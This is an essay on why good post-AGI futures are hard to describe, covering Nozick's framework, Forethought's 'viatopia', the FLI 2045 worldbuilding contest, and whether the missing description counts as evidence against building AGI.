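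Karl Marx's refusal to describe a socialist society in advance shows the risk of having no plan. McManus (2026), in *Utopia and the socialist imagination*, recalls that Marx mocked utopians for writing recipes for the "cookshops of the future". Popper pointed out that after taking power, Lenin complained that no socialist had written about the practical problems of running an economy, and his government had to improvise. The Bolsheviks still used force to pursue socialism, even though they had no detailed description of it.

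### Frameworks instead of blueprints

Robert Nozick tried to avoid choosing one way of life for everybody. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he listed Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Picasso, Moses and several dozen others, and asked whether one kind of society could be best for all of them. His framework of voluntary communities, which Danaher later borrowed, deals well with Karnofsky's complaint about homogeneity because a monastery and a surfing town could both exist.

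Nozick's communities compete for members, and in the ideal case everyone in a community benefits from everyone else's presence. This competition protects people. If a town treats its baker badly, another town that wants bread will offer her something better. Under full automation no town needs a baker, so her protection depends on whether other people want her company. Charming people would still get plenty of offers, but someone who was ill or difficult might get none. The right to leave does little for a person no other community will admit, so the framework would need at least a secure income for everyone and some communities that had to accept anyone. It would also need an institution to enforce the right to leave, and that institution would hold a lot of power.

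William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, avoids a blueprint in a different way. On the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he said that companies are heading towards a vision that is "just a void". He added that even as a moral philosopher he has "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AIs would look like.

Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) argues that almost nobody has set out a positive vision of life after superintelligence, and that the change will be too fast and too large for people to muddle through. But it advises against committing to an ideal society, because people would probably choose the wrong one. It suggests aiming for a "viatopia", an intermediate state from which people could still reach many very good futures. Such a society would be safe from catastrophe, keep its options open, and be able to think well collectively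 about where to go next. Similarly, an 18-year-old who has no idea what career she wants can finish school and stay out of debt.

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* lists some ways to keep options open:

- prevent anyone from using AGI to set up an autocracy
- put off decisions about who governs space
- give new global institutions an explicit end date
- generally try to slow the intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI

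The end dates are a good idea because otherwise the first people to write the rules would bind everyone who came later. MacAskill's support for slowing down puts him fairly close to Russell, who would also like people to have more time to think.

One of Forethought's readers objected that there is no "we" able to hold such a discussion, since people can't agree on much that matters. Others worried that there was too little time and that most visions so far came from the heads of AI companies. Another liked the idea so much that they wanted viatopia "all the way down", meaning a society that never settles on a final answer.

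That suggestion exposes a gap in the proposal. People might have to live in the intermediate state for generations, and they would need an income and something worthwhile to do while humanity decided what should come next. Russell could therefore still ask what life in the viatopia would be like. MacAskill's answer is most useful on control, where it gives people a definite aim without requiring them to agree on how to spend their days.

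In *Principles for a New Utopianism* (2026), Stephen Cave, who directs a Cambridge research centre on the future of intelligence, argues that avoiding an apocalypse is not enough, and that if AGI is going to transform society, people must decide which transformations they want. He draws on the turmoil of the twentieth century to propose a pragmatic utopianism founded on humility and hope, and asks how AGI could help establish the conditions for human flourishing.

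Describing conditions is a sensible middle course between planning a future in detail and not describing one at all. A planner can specify that everyone has a home, free time and a vote without deciding how people spend that time. But people disagree about which conditions matter. Supporters of a job guarantee would include paid work, and Danaher would leave it out. Some readers may also be wary of the essay because researchers at Google and Google DeepMind started the platform that published it, the DeepMind Institute, though its essays give their authors' views and not the company's.

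### A contest to imagine 2045

In 2022 the Future of Life Institute, which later called for a ban on superintelligence, offered up to $100,000 in prizes for descriptions of hopeful worlds with AGI. According to the institute's *Worldbuilding competition*, 352 people in 144 teams from 44 countries entered, and 20 entries became finalists. Entrants had to assume that the year was 2045, that AGI had existed for at least five years, and that AI was transforming the world "sector by sector". They also had to assume that the United States, the European Union and China had kept an uneasy balance of power, and that there had been no major war or other global catastrophe.

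Each team had to submit:

- a timeline from 2022 to 2045, with two events and one statistic for every year
- two stories of 750 to 1,000 words, each following one person through a day in 2045
- short answers to a set of questions about the world
- an original piece of art, music, video or other media

These requirements address some weaknesses of earlier utopias. The timeline requires an author to explain how people got there, and the stories require her to describe someone's daily life, which Scott Alexander found missing from Bostrom's book. Writing two stories about different people also makes it harder to give everyone the same life.

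The ground rules were much less demanding about work. They did not require machines to be able to do every job cheaply, or people to have stopped working for a living. If AI was still changing the world one sector at a time, a character could have an ordinary job in a sector it had not yet reached. So a team could write a good entry without addressing the hardest version of Russell's question.

CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022) reports that a joint team from two Cambridge research centres, one of them Cave's, won second prize. Imagine a World, a podcast about the winning entries, explains that in the team's world, called "Core Central", one central AGI system becomes the model of government for the whole planet, which eventually moves beyond nation states. A single world government would make it easier to tax machines that could otherwise be moved abroad. But people who disliked the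 system's decisions would have no other country to go to, so they would need a way to overrule or replace it.

Another entrant said on the Future of Life Institute's podcast that it was "extremely contrived" for AGI to arrive even as fast as it does in the story and for people still to handle it carefully enough to survive. That speed looks more plausible in 2026 than it did then, but it is still doubtful that people would be careful enough.

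### Does the missing description count against AGI?

Russell's inference can mean two things. It could mean that the failure to describe a good world is evidence that there isn't one. How strong that evidence is depends on how likely the search was to miss a good world that did exist:

chance that a good world exists, after a failed search = (p × m) / (p × m + 1 − p)

Here p is the chance you gave it before the search, and m is the chance that the search would miss a good world. Suppose p is 50%. If m is 90%, the failed search lowers your estimate only to about 47%. If m is 20%, your estimate falls to about 17%.

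History suggests that people often fail to predict how life will change. Nobody in 1800 could have described an ordinary day in 2026, with its video calls and package holidays. Martha Lane Fox helped found the travel site lastminute.com in the early days of the web. She recalls in *Time to write our own rules* (2026) that she and her colleagues could see that the internet might change how people booked a weekend away, but they "had no idea what it would do to politics or to relationships".

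People can describe some things in advance, however. In a book published in 1795, the philosopher Condorcet predicted that medicine would lengthen lives, that slavery would end, that women would have equal rights and that insurance would support people in old age. He didn't know about telephones, but he described several features that make today's world worth living in. Russell wants to know how people would support themselves and why they would bother to learn. These questions are closer to Condorcet's than to Lane Fox's, and answering them requires no more detail about gadgets than Condorcet gave.

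People can also badly misjudge which problems will be hard. In *Six Gutenberg Revolutions in a Row* (Liu, Palmer and Erkers, 2026), the novelist and historian Ada Palmer says that the fourteenth-century poet Petrarch expected people to defeat war more easily than plague. They have made more progress against plague. She concludes that some scientific problems have turned out easier than social ones. Since Russell's question is mostly about society, her example is a reason to doubt that an answer will emerge on its own once the technology works.

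The inference could also mean that people shouldn't take a huge risk until somebody has given them a good reason to expect it to go well. This version doesn't depend on whether a good world exists. A family might go on holiday to a town it knows nothing about, because it can come home, but it would want to know a lot more before emigrating with no right of return.

The comparison with 1800 supports Russell on this point. Industrialisation went well in the end partly because people could correct it. Early factories were dreadful places to work, and nobody had planned what to do about them, but workers had the bargaining power to win shorter hours, safer factories and eventually the vote. Full automation could take away that bargaining power along with the jobs. If it did, people could not count on being able to fix problems they had failed to foresee.

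But delay also does harm. About four in ten children born in 1800 died before the age of five, and if people had refused all new machinery until someone could describe the result, children would have kept dying at that rate for many more generations. Russell's demand for "completely solid" answers about how people would flourish may be impossible to meet, in which case his 50-year pause would never end.

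People need to know in advance how they would keep an income and enough power to change course, because they might not get a second chance at either. If nobody has explained how people would stay in control, that is a strong reason not to build AGI. A missing account of daily life is a weak reason, since people can try spending their afternoons in choirs or in virtual worlds and switch if they prefer the other.

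### Impossible, hard or neglected

If the main problem is neglect, more effort should produce better descriptions, and there are signs of neglect. Karnofsky looked for a branch of social science that studied good futures and found only a small field rooted in literary criticism. When he went to its annual conference, several people told him they had come because "It was close by." He contrasts this with the large literature on how to run auctions. Amodei wrote in 2024 that he and Anthropic had said little about the benefits of AI because they thought they could do more to affect the risks. He also didn't want to sound like a propagandist, a prophet or a science fiction writer.

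Still, Russell has asked hundreds of people, and icely points to dozens of essays about good futures and a series of more than 70 posts by a single author. Many people have spent a little time on the question, but very few have worked out the economy, daily life and the transition in a single account. A fair test would be to pay several teams of economists and novelists to work on full automation for a few years, and have outsiders criticize each draft. If the later drafts withstood objections that had defeated the earlier ones, neglect would have been much of the problem.

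If good worlds exist but are hard to describe, people should also dislike accurate descriptions of lives they would enjoy. Researchers could test this with a simple survey. They could describe a real and fairly happy way of life, such as retirement in Denmark, in the style of a utopia without naming it, and ask people to rate it alongside the imagined utopias. If it also scored below 4 out of 5, that would suggest Karnofsky's results were due more to the style of the descriptions than to the worlds described. A town could also try a four-month working year, with residents rating the idea beforehand and again after living with it.

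Computer models could test whether the economy of a proposed future would work. In *Artificial Utopia*, Oswald (2025) proposes simulating new institutions, such as citizens' assemblies and democratically run firms, before anyone tries them on real people. A simulation might show that a community's best-paid members keep leaving until it can no longer support the rest. It would be much less useful for finding out whether people would feel their lives had a point, because the programmer would have to assume how the simulated people feel.

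To show that a good world is impossible, someone would have to find two things that people can't do without but can't have together. The obvious candidates are machines that can do everything and people who are needed. These would conflict if people could be needed only for what they produce, but a friend or a choir can need someone for other reasons. If attempts kept failing at the same point, that would be weaker evidence of impossibility. It would be more convincing if people with secure incomes, company and real responsibilities still lost the will to learn, and their children did too. Three-year trials are far too short to find that out, and a trial that followed two generations would take longer than Russell's 50-year pause.
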